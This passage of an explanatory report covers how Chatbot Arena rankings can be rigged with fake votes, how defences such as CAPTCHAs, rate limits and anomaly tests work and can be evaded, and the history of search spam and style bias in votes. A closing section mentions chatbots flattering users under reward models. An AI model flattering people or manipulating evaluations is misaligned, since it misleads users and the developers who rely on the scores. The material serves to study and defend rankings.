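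In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on a model's score because the Bradley-Terry fit keeps its predicted and actual wins equal. If a model had a 95% chance of winning a battle that it lost, deleting the battle removes 0.95 of a predicted win but no actual win, so the model's score rises to make up the difference. Deleting a loss to an equally strong opponent removes only half a predicted win.

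The two votes may have been careless, or the weaker models may really have given better answers. This method measures how nearly tied the two versions were. An attacker could not have used it, because it requires deleting other people's votes after seeing all the results.

Other rankings took more removals. These are some of the results:

| Ranking | Removals that changed first place | Share of the total |
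|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Arena for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues think MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions, was more stable because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. They may be right, but it also compared only six models, which could have made it easier for one to be well ahead. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile even when nobody disputes who won each game.

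Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that do little to separate good models from bad ones. Arena could also use their method to find the few votes that first place depends on and have someone check them.

### Logins, limits and statistical tests

No platform can stop an attacker who hires enough real people to vote, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack.

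Requiring a login linked to an email address, phone number or social media account makes each false identity more expensive. Honest voters usually have one of these already and pay nothing, though some may leave or ask different questions if they can't be anonymous. A limit on interactions per account forces the attacker to obtain more accounts. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, add only a small cost to each action because attackers can pay a service to solve them.

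Arena had several of these defences by late 2024, including commercial bot detection, a CAPTCHA system and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 prompts and vote on the answers. The program voted for a tie each time to avoid affecting the ranking, and the site accepted the votes. A program could therefore get past the initial checks, but Arena might still have discarded the votes later.

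The later checks look for voters with unusual preferences. Arena can use past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to cast each vote, then multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole sequence. If ordinary users prefer a certain model half the time, the chance that one of them will choose it seven times in a row is 1 in 128, or 0.8%. A test that flags any sequence less likely than 1% would flag anyone who did this, along with up to one honest voter in a hundred.

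This works only for people who vote often. The 1,670,250 votes in the simulation came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each, and three or four votes are too few to show a pattern. Clickbot.A's operator exploited the same weakness by limiting each internet address to 20 clicks.

An attacker can also look normal by voting with the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that this defeated their basic test. To catch such attackers, they propose publishing a slightly wrong ranking. Honest voters judge the answers in front of them, so the errors should hardly affect their votes. An attacker who copies the ranking will copy its errors too, and the platform can look for voters who agree with the false order more than the true one.

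In their simulations, larger errors made it possible to catch attackers sooner but also moved models further from their correct ranks. The method seems a poor fit for Arena, which sells evaluations to developers who care about differences of a single rank. Anyone could also work out the true ranking from the votes Arena promised to publish.

Min and colleagues also tested a filter that suspended voters who gave the same response 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A test for unusual voters also worked until the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes. Its detection rate then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.

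They also tried ignoring upsets, on the theory that many false votes are wins for the weaker model. When they discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the most effective attacks still moved a model up six or seven places instead of about ten. This filter would also badly distort honest results. A model that beats another 75% of the time would appear to win every time, because the filter would delete its losses.

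### What AI agents change

The 2025 cost estimates assumed that imitating a varied crowd of people was expensive. AI agents can now operate a web browser, think of new questions, read the answers, vote at irregular times and get past many CAPTCHAs. Defences that rely on imitating people being difficult are therefore much less effective.

Most of the $2.20 price per prompt was for AI output, at early 2025 prices. If the price per prompt fell by 90%, the $99,000 attack would cost $9,900. Longer answers and more models to tell apart would raise the cost, and nobody seems to have published an updated estimate. The number of votes needed depends only on the votes already cast and the gaps between scores, not on AI.

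Agents do not make phone numbers, old accounts or proof of identity much cheaper. If Arena gave more weight to voters with a long, consistent record, an attacker would have to maintain many accounts for months before they were useful. TrustRank hindered link farms in a similar way. But Arena depends on casual visitors, most of whom vote only a few times.

### Known attacks and bets on the ranking

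In a January 2025 note to the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is weak evidence that there had been none, because a careful attack would look like ordinary voting. An anonymous internet user later claimed to have made thousands of dollars by casting automated votes and betting on the ranking. Arena's team replied that its defences would have stopped the attack, but outsiders could not check either claim. There is still no publicly confirmed case of false votes changing a model's place.

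People with no connection to a developer may want to change the ranking because they have bet on it, as Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out. Castle sells bot detection and benefits from such worries, but the motive is real. On a prediction market, people buy shares in an outcome, and each share typically pays $1 if that outcome occurs. A 12-cent share in an unlikely model therefore returns more than eight times its price if that model comes first.

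Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, has settled many such bets by Arena's scores. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* describes a 2025 market with 502 traders and a volume of $135,000. The scores at noon New York time on a single day decided the result, and alphabetical order would have broken a tie. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* describes a smaller market, which had attracted about $8,000 across four possible outcomes in June 2026. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists bets worth $95,000 on how high any model would score by the end of 2026.

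Volume is the total amount traded, and a manipulator could win only a fraction of it. Buying many shares also raises their price. A manipulator would not have recovered the cost of a $99,000 attack from these markets, but could easily have recovered the cost of one that took a few hundred dollars. Some bets on AI rankings involve more money. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* also lists a market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, with a volume of $1.88 million.

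A bettor who casts false votes leaves a trail when collecting the winnings. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so investigators can see which accounts profited, though not always who owns them. A developer promoting its own model collects no winnings, so it leaves no such trail.

If Arena discovers false votes, it can delete them and recalculate every score. This repairs the ranking more completely than a refund repairs the damage from click fraud. But a prediction market that settles on the ranking at noon will already have paid the winners if the correction comes later.

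## How did publishers write pages for the ranking, and how did search engines respond?

Spammers started with the text because a page's owner writes every word of it, while links and clicks come at least partly from other people. Publishers then changed what they wrote each time search engines changed how they judged text.

### Repeated and hidden words

Early search engines scored text mostly by counting words. A common formula, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's share of all the words on a page by a measure of how rare the word is on other pages. If "camera" appears 3 times on a 300-word page, its share is 1%. Adding the word 27 more times, a tactic called keyword stuffing, raises the share to 30/327, or about 9%, and multiplies the page's score for that word by about nine. Farooq also describes a broader version, in which spammers add many unrelated words to a page so that it matches many different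 searches. This works best with rare words, because few other pages contain them.

Pages stuffed with extra words put readers off, so spammers hid the words. They wrote black text on a black background or used meta tags, which are notes in a page's code that browsers do not display. Search engines responded by mostly ignoring the tags, so they also lost the accurate descriptions that honest owners had written there.

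A better formula could also limit the reward for repetition. Google's traditional ranking resembled one called Okapi BM25, as Nayak explained in the 2025 call whose notes the Justice Department published as a court exhibit. In a simple form of BM25 with a typical setting, a word that appears f times on a page contributes

2.2f / (f + 1.2)

multiplied by the word's rarity. One appearance counts as 1, ten as 1.96 and a hundred as 2.17, and the figure can never exceed 2.2. Stuffing can still double a word's contribution, but after the first few repetitions it adds almost nothing.

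### BMW's German website

Spammers could hide much more text by cloaking, which means sending one page to a search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) and another to everybody else. The crawler usually identifies itself when it requests a page, and spammers can also recognize it by keeping lists of the internet addresses it uses.

In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German website from its index for something very similar. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, explained in *Ramping up on international webspam* that the crawler saw pages full of text, but a reader's browser immediately ran a script that loaded a completely different page. Google calls such hidden pages doorway pages, and BMW's repeated words such as "Neuwagen", German for "new car", according to *Google Puts the Brakes On BMW's Ranking* (Bailor, 2006).

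Osborne Clarke's *BMW site blacklisting raises issues* reports that Netbooster, the agency that made the pages, argued that search engines could not read BMW's real site because of how it was programmed. This defence has some merit, since BMW does sell new cars and people searching for them might well want its site. But a search engine that accepted it would have to trust every site's own description of pages that the search engine could not read.

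BMW was back in Google's index within days. Search Engine Roundtable's *BMW German Back in the Index* (2006) complained that most sites removed for cloaking waited far longer. It also accused BMW of continuing to cloak, because Google still held a copy of a keyword-stuffed page. A commenter on Cutts's *Recent reinclusions* noticed that the copy dated from 28 January, before the removal, so it probably didn't show that BMW was still cloaking.

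A search engine can look for cloaking by fetching a page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the copies. This test wrongly flags news sites and other pages that change between visits. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour describe an improvement by Wu and Davison, who fetched two copies each way. They counted the words that appeared in both crawler copies but neither browser copy, or the reverse, and flagged the page if the count was too high. Wu and Davison found cloaking in 3% of one set of pages and 9% of another.

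Cloaking is fairly easy to prohibit, because the search engine only has to check whether everyone sees the same page, not whether the page is good. A publisher who showed everyone the same mediocre article did not break a rule against cloaking.

### Content farms

A content farm publishes huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for. The best known belonged to Demand Media, a company founded in 2006 that owned the advice site eHow. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) explains how the company chose subjects. One program analyzed what people were searching for, which words advertisers were buying, and what was already online. A second turned the resulting keywords into headlines, which an editor checked before offering them to freelance writers.

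Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, worked for the company for just over forty hours and earned $360. His article *In Demand* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010) describes a list of about 270,000 available titles, most paying between $3 and $15. One was "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". His first piece, on the medical uses of a plant, took three hours and paid $15. He soon learned to choose easy subjects and do less research, and finished a piece on lawnmower recalls in about twenty minutes.

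Demand Media expected every dollar it spent on articles in the third quarter of 2008 to bring in $1.58. At that rate, a $15 article would eventually earn $23.70. Each piece made so little profit that the company needed an enormous number of them, and by mid-2010 it was producing more than 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. The company as a whole lost $22 million in 2009.

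Some of this writing was good. Spangler interviewed a former bank employee who had written around 7,000 pieces, and he found her writing concise, easy to understand and clearly better than his own. Other farms spent much less. The Google engineer HJ Kim recalled, in another 2025 call whose notes the Justice Department published, that some paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. Some spammers copied other people's pages instead. When search engines began to penalise duplicates, the spammers rephrased the copies, a practice called article spinning.

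The farms depended heavily on Google. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* estimated that Google supplied 26 to 32% of Demand Media's visitors. In its share prospectus, the company warned investors that search engines often changed their formulas.

### Panda

On 24 February 2011 Google released Panda, a change that Demand Media's investors had reason to fear. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the update noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States, nearly four times the share that Google later gave for Penguin, its update against bad links.

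Panda started with human judgments. Amit Singhal, then head of Google's ranking team, and Cutts told Wired that March that Google had shown websites to outside testers. Google asked them questions such as whether they would give a site their credit card number or trust its medical advice for their children. Engineers then built a classifier, a program that sorts sites into categories, to reproduce the testers' judgments.

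A Google patent filed in 2008 describes a method of this kind. As *Might Quality Ratings Influence Web Page Rankings?* explains, people score the pages of a sample of sites from 1 to 5. A computer measures other features of those sites, such as their PageRank and how often people click on them, and works out which combinations go with high and low scores. It can then predict a score for a site that nobody has rated. Google never confirmed that Panda used this patent.

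The method extends a few thousand judgments to millions of sites. The classifier relies on features that correlated with good ratings in the sample, not on whether an article is true, so a publisher may be able to copy those features without doing anything else that the raters liked.

Google could check Panda's results against data from a browser extension, released a week earlier, that let people hide sites they disliked from their search results. Panda didn't use this data, yet it demoted 84% of the several dozen sites that users had blocked most. This is strong evidence that Panda demoted many of the sites that ordinary users disliked. It doesn't show how many good sites Panda demoted by mistake, because people had no reason to block those.

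In April Google extended Panda to all searches in English and began to use some of the blocking data in the ranking. Google (2011) estimated that the new signals affected about 2% of American searches. Blocking a rival's site might now lower its rank, and Google could no longer use the data as an independent check. In August Google extended Panda to most other languages, where it typically affected 6 to 9% of searches, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

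Panda missed some low-quality sites and demoted some useful ones. Outside measurements suggested that the first version largely missed eHow, the most famous content farm, which fell in the rankings only after the April revision. eHow's owner, Demand Media, later reported a 20% drop in visits from search engines, according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media* (2011). DaniWeb, a long-running forum for programmers, also lost much of its search traffic and took months to recover.

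Forums were at particular risk because Panda assessed whole sites. Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) warned that poor pages on one part of a site could lower the ranking of all the others. This made sense for a content farm with many interchangeable articles but was harsher on a forum, where a thoughtful answer may sit among hundreds of careless ones.

### How publishers learned what quality looks like

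The same guidance listed 23 questions that engineers asked themselves when they wrote programs to judge quality, including whether a reader would trust the article, whether an expert wrote it, and whether it was "short, unsubstantial, or otherwise lacking in helpful specifics". Google refused to reveal the actual signals so that people could not game them, but publishers searched the questions for clues. In Blind Five Year Old's *Translating Panda Questions*, a search marketer wondered whether the question about experts meant that Google was looking at bylines.

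Publishers got a much longer list of clues from the manual that Google gives its search quality raters, the thousands of people, mostly contractors, who judge search results. In a typical task, a rater compares two sets of results for the same search, one from the current formula and one from a proposed change, and judges how well each serves the user. The raters' scores do not determine the rank of any individual site. Google's *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) explains that the company published the manual in 2013 partly to help site owners understand what it looks for.

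Raters' scores affect rankings indirectly. Engineers build most signals by fitting formulas to data that includes those scores, as Kim explained in the call notes that the Justice Department published. If raters consistently prefer pages with a certain feature, a signal that detects it may get more weight.

The manual tells raters to consider expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, especially for pages that could affect a reader's health or money. The *General Guidelines* (2019) include a section on finding out who runs a website and who wrote the page. Publishers responded by adding author biographies, lists of qualifications, and lines naming a doctor who had reviewed the article. Many also made their articles longer. Google has said repeatedly that a byline or a high word count doesn't in itself raise a page's rank, but publishers could not check this, and both changes were easy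 to make.

Some of these changes helped readers, who could now check who had written the medical advice they were reading. But a biography is much easier to produce than expertise. In November 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of invented writers, with fake biographies and computer-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher blamed an outside supplier and removed the articles.

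Suppose a reader or a classifier uses experts' biographies to identify careful health articles, and that 200 of 1,000 articles are careful and 800 are careless. If 90% of the careful articles and 10% of the careless ones have an expert's biography, then 180 careful and 80 careless articles have one, and an article with a biography has a 69% chance of being careful. If biographies bring visitors, careless publishers will add them too. Once 90% of the careless articles have one, the chance falls to 180/900, or 20%, which is no better than picking an article at random.

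The same thing can happen to any visible marker of quality that is easier to copy than the quality itself. Search engines or their raters reward the marker, publishers copy it, and it stops indicating quality. Honest publishers may still have to keep it, because an article without an author biography now looks worse than average.

### Is Google getting worse?

By the early 2020s many people were complaining that search results had filled up with articles of this sort. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint on product reviews in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. From August 2022 to September 2023 they repeatedly ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

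They chose reviews because many contain affiliate links, which pay the site a commission if a reader follows one and buys the product. The site earns the same commission whether or not anybody has tested the product. These were the shares of pages with affiliate links:

| Source of the pages | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Bing | 42% |
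| ChatNoir, a simple research search engine | 18% |
| A large collection of popular web pages | 2.35% |

The last row is a poor comparison, because most web pages have nothing to do with shopping. ChatNoir is a fairer one because it was given the same searches, but reviews made up 39% of its results, against 54% of Google's. Google may therefore have returned more affiliate links partly because it was better at finding what people asked for. The claim in the paper's abstract that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing is too strong, since none of these figures reaches half.

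On average, pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links than those lower down, and were longer, easier to read and more repetitive. The correlations were close to perfect, but they were calculated from averages for each of the 20 positions, and averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual pages. Bevendorff and colleagues could not use these features to predict where a given page would rank. Longer texts also reuse more of their words, so some of the repetition may come from length alone.

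Two of the researchers also visited the sites that appeared most often and sorted them by hand. Of 45 sites in Google's results, they classed only one as an authentic review site, 11 as review farms or spam, and 14 as magazines or newspapers that published reviews on the side. They sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm.

Google released several updates against this material during the year, and they worked for a while. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links in the results dropped sharply after September 2022. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their rankings. Some spam sites had started as apparently legitimate review sites, then suddenly began publishing masses of product listings copied from Amazon.

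Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the beginning, so the answer to the title's question is not a simple yes. Bing started out worse and improved more. But the vocabulary of the pages became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, which Bevendorff and colleagues took as a sign that the writing had not improved. The study covered only one kind of search, probably the kind most attractive to spammers.

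### Borrowed reputations

Some newspapers and magazines rented out their reputations, which take decades to build and so should be much harder to copy than a biography. They let outside companies publish coupons, product reviews or betting guides on their sites in return for a share of the income. The pages ranked far higher there than they would have on an unknown site. Search marketers call this parasite SEO. Confino (2024), in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, described it as one of two things spoiling search results, along with spam made with AI.

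In March 2024 Google announced rules against both. The first prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help people. Google's older rule focused on automatically generated text. The new one applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so it covers the content farms of 2010 as well as their automated successors. In April 2024 Google said that this and other changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check the figure.

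The other rule, against "site reputation abuse", took effect in May 2024. It first prohibited outside companies' pages only if the host site had little involvement in producing them. Publishers could say that their own editors supervised the work, and Google could hardly verify this. In November, Google expanded the rule to cover any outside content used mainly to exploit the host's ranking, however closely the host was involved. The review and coupon sections of several well-known news sites lost most of their places in search results.

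A year later, on 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into how Google applies this rule. The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news publishers for a common and legitimate way of making money, which might breach the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on the largest online platforms. In *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*, Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

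Both sides have a reasonable case. A casino guide does not become more reliable because a newspaper hosts it, and if Google ranks it higher because of the newspaper, a small site with a better guide loses visitors. But a newspaper may also publish a partner's useful product tests, and Google competes with newspapers for advertising. Google therefore has to decide which of its competitors' commercial pages deserve to be seen, much as it once decided which clicks advertisers should pay for.

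### Pages written by AI

Demand Media paid at least $3 for an article, and the farms that Kim remembered paid 50 cents. AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English. At $10 per million tokens, a 1,500-word article costs two cents. The article will also have correct spelling, clear headings and an appropriate length, which once took a writer or editor some effort.

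It is hard to tell how much AI-written text reaches readers. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of newly published English articles, but only 14% of those that ranked in Google. The software company Ahrefs found some AI-written text on 86.5% of high-ranking pages. The two figures are compatible, because a page with one paragraph rewritten by a model counts in the second but probably not in the first. Ahrefs also found almost no relationship between a page's rank and the share of it that AI had written. Both companies relied on software that guesses whether a model wrote a text, and both sell services to people who want to rank higher.

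Google does not prohibit pages just because AI wrote them. In January 2025 it told its raters to give the lowest score to pages made almost entirely of copied or AI-generated material with little effort, originality or value for readers. Kim said the following month that people complained about page quality more than anything else, and that AI was making it worse. By 2026 a good model could write an article that looked like days of work, so raters could no longer judge effort by how polished the text was. They would have to check whether the article contained anything new, such as a measurement or an interview, and whether that material was real.

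## Does presentation win votes, and can its effect be removed?

Voters on an arena have much the same problem as Google's raters, but they have no manual. Checking whether an answer is right takes work, but anyone can see at once how long it is, how neatly it is laid out and how friendly it sounds. If voters rely on these things, a developer can move up the leaderboard without improving what its model knows or can do.

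### Long answers with mistakes in them

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this by having GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways: correctly, with minor or major factual errors, or with the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind of answer came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors, on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

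On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before choosing. Twenty people with a master's degree or higher judged a sample of 200. These are some of the resulting Elo scores:

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
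| Long, grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |

By the rating formula, crowd workers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, and experts would do so 31% of the time. Some versions appeared in only 28 of the experts' comparisons, so those scores are rough, but the 270-point gap between the first two rows of the experts' ratings is probably too large to be due to chance.

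Wu and Aji also asked people to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This did not help the crowd workers, who gave short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955 points.

Unlike these workers, Arena's voters ask their own questions and aren't paid. Some will know the subject well enough to notice a mistake. Others ask because they don't know the answer, and may be no better at checking it than the workers were.

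### Style control, step by step

In August 2024 Arena's organisers introduced a correction called style control, which changes the calculation of the scores and leaves the voting as it was. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains the method. It measures four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. For each feature, the program calculates

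(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The program then rescales each measure so that 1 is one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between two answers. If z₁ to z₄ are the rescaled differences, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

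P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

The scores a and b are in the units research papers use, so multiplying them by about 174 gives leaderboard points. The style coefficients g₁ to g₄ are the same for every model. The program estimates the scores and coefficients together from the recorded votes. A model's adjusted score, a or b, estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

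Suppose models A and B are equally good in substance, but A's answer is longer in 800 of their 1,000 battles and B's is longer in the other 200. The difference in length is always one standard deviation, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. A therefore wins 480 of the 800 battles and 80 of the 200, or 56% overall, and ordinary scores would put it 42 points ahead.

With length as the only style feature, the fit has to satisfy two equations:

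a − b + g = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

a − b − g = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405

Adding them gives a = b, so the adjusted scores are equal. The coefficient g is 0.405, which gives the longer answer an advantage of about 70 points in any one battle.

If A had instead won 70% of the 800 battles and 50% of the 200, its ordinary lead would be 115 points and its adjusted lead 74. Style control would then remove only the part of A's lead that was associated with length.

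The 200 battles in which A wrote less are essential, because if A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the fit could not separate the effect of A's length from that of A's quality. Real models can come close to this. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model has its own formatting habits. ChatGPT, for instance, used elaborate formatting, while Claude kept its structure minimal. The fit therefore depends mostly on answers that break from their model's habits.

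### Arena's first adjusted rankings

LMSYS had wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. Style control went some way towards explaining both. These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024, when Arena still gave tied ranks:

| Model | Ordinary | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
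| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The length coefficient was 0.249, so between otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer gained about 43 points and would win 56% of battles. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold were worth only 3 to 5 points each. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor.

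Judging by the ranks, formatting seems to have mattered more than those coefficients indicate. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while adjusting for length alone moved it up two. Longer answers usually contain more lists and headings, so the regression splits their effect across several coefficients. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

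Style control began as an option that readers could switch on. It has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Other platforms have adopted the idea. Compar:IA applies a version by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that adjusts for both style and how long an answer takes to load.

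The coefficients do not transfer well between settings. Arena went back to ordinary scores for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran two small arenas in October 2026 to compare models that AI agents had trained. The length coefficient rose from 0.17 in the first arena to 0.39 in the second, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. These estimates are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes, so chance could explain a good part of the change.

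In the raw data from the first arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

### Tone and emoji

By early 2025 many new models had started to sound enthusiastic. Arena's 22 April 2025 post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the measured features. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

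Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them and were disappointed by milder answers.

With these features included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said it would soon offer the adjustment in every category. But the style control that Huang, Wang and colleagues copied from Arena in October 2026 still had only the four original features, so the default apparently does not adjust for tone.

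### What 137,293 French votes add

The most detailed current evidence comes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from conversations in French, excluding ties. One of the three researchers works for Compar:IA. They measured only the text voters could see when they voted, which matters because about 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

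They used the same kind of regression as Arena, but with more features and with plain differences in place of relative ones, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with Arena's. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for each standard deviation by which one answer exceeds the other:

| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
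| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

A 19% increase in the odds raises the win rate in an otherwise even battle from 50% to 54.3%, and an 11% increase raises it to 52.6%. The estimates shrink from left to right because these features tend to appear together, as they do in Arena's data, although the estimate for code blocks rises slightly in the last column. The estimate for lists in that column is too small to distinguish from zero.

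Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, averaged over the answer. If the windows average 40 different words, the score is 0.8. Simpler measures fall as a text gets longer because common words recur, and using a fixed window avoids this. The measure had almost no correlation with length, and its coefficient stayed clearly positive when the researchers removed common function words or capitalised words. It might still reflect content, since answers with many specific details or technical terms also use more different words.

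With all features included, bold text raised the odds of winning a vote by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked several. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen more of what a model can do. But voters choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

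These features do little to predict individual votes. The regression predicted the winner of 63.5% of battles with only formatting included and 64.2% with all features. But on a crowded leaderboard, the adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The rankings on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which uses a different adjustment and more recent votes, changed just as much. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508, from the French company Mistral, from second to 28th.

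### Do adjusted rankings measure ability better?

Many people would find a list with GPT-5.3 at the top more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues did not want to rely on such expectations, so they compared Compar:IA's rankings with tests that do not use votes. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Test | Models compared | Ordinary ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
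|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven tests. Adjusting for everything lowered it with every test except Aider Polyglot. If style control removed only a bias and preserved the signal of ability, the correlations should have risen.

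The seven-out-of-seven result is weaker evidence against style control than it sounds. Many of the same models appear in several of the tests, so the results are not independent. Each of the seven differences for formatting was also small enough to be chance. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508 were missing from the Epoch index, so it could not be used to check the two largest moves. Most of the tests score only whether the final answer is correct, but chatbot users may also want a clear explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues concluded that the data do not show which ranking is better, and recommended publishing both.

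### Bias or quality?

In the example of models A and B, the longer answer won 60% of the time. Voters may have mistaken length for care, or the longer answer may have included a step or a warning that the shorter one left out. The votes and the adjusted scores would be the same either way, but style control removes a bias in the first case and takes away credit that A had earned in the second.

Some of the French results fit the second explanation. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among short answers but by only 6.3% among long ones, as one would expect if short answers often leave out something useful and long ones seldom do. Code blocks raised the odds in programming questions and lowered them in writing tasks, so voters were not rewarding formatting regardless of the task. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite a 2018 review of 103 studies, with 12,201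 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals help people remember and apply what they read. Those studies used teaching material, but people who ask chatbots questions are often trying to learn something too.

Other evidence points towards bias. Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred long answers that were badly wrong, which is hard to explain as a preference for completeness. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained AI models on 15 million pairs of forum answers to predict which answer in each pair had more votes. With larger models and more training data, the models got better at rejecting well-written answers that were wrong or irrelevant, and style influenced them less. They did not get better at predicting subjective judgments, including Arena's votes, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a preference for style in those judgments.

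*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made a reward model, a program that scores answers while a developer trains a chatbot, less sensitive to features such as length and flattery. Chatbots trained with it became less wordy and flattered users less, and an AI judge rated their answers about as good as before. If the judge was right, developers can remove some of a reward model's preferences without much loss in answer quality.

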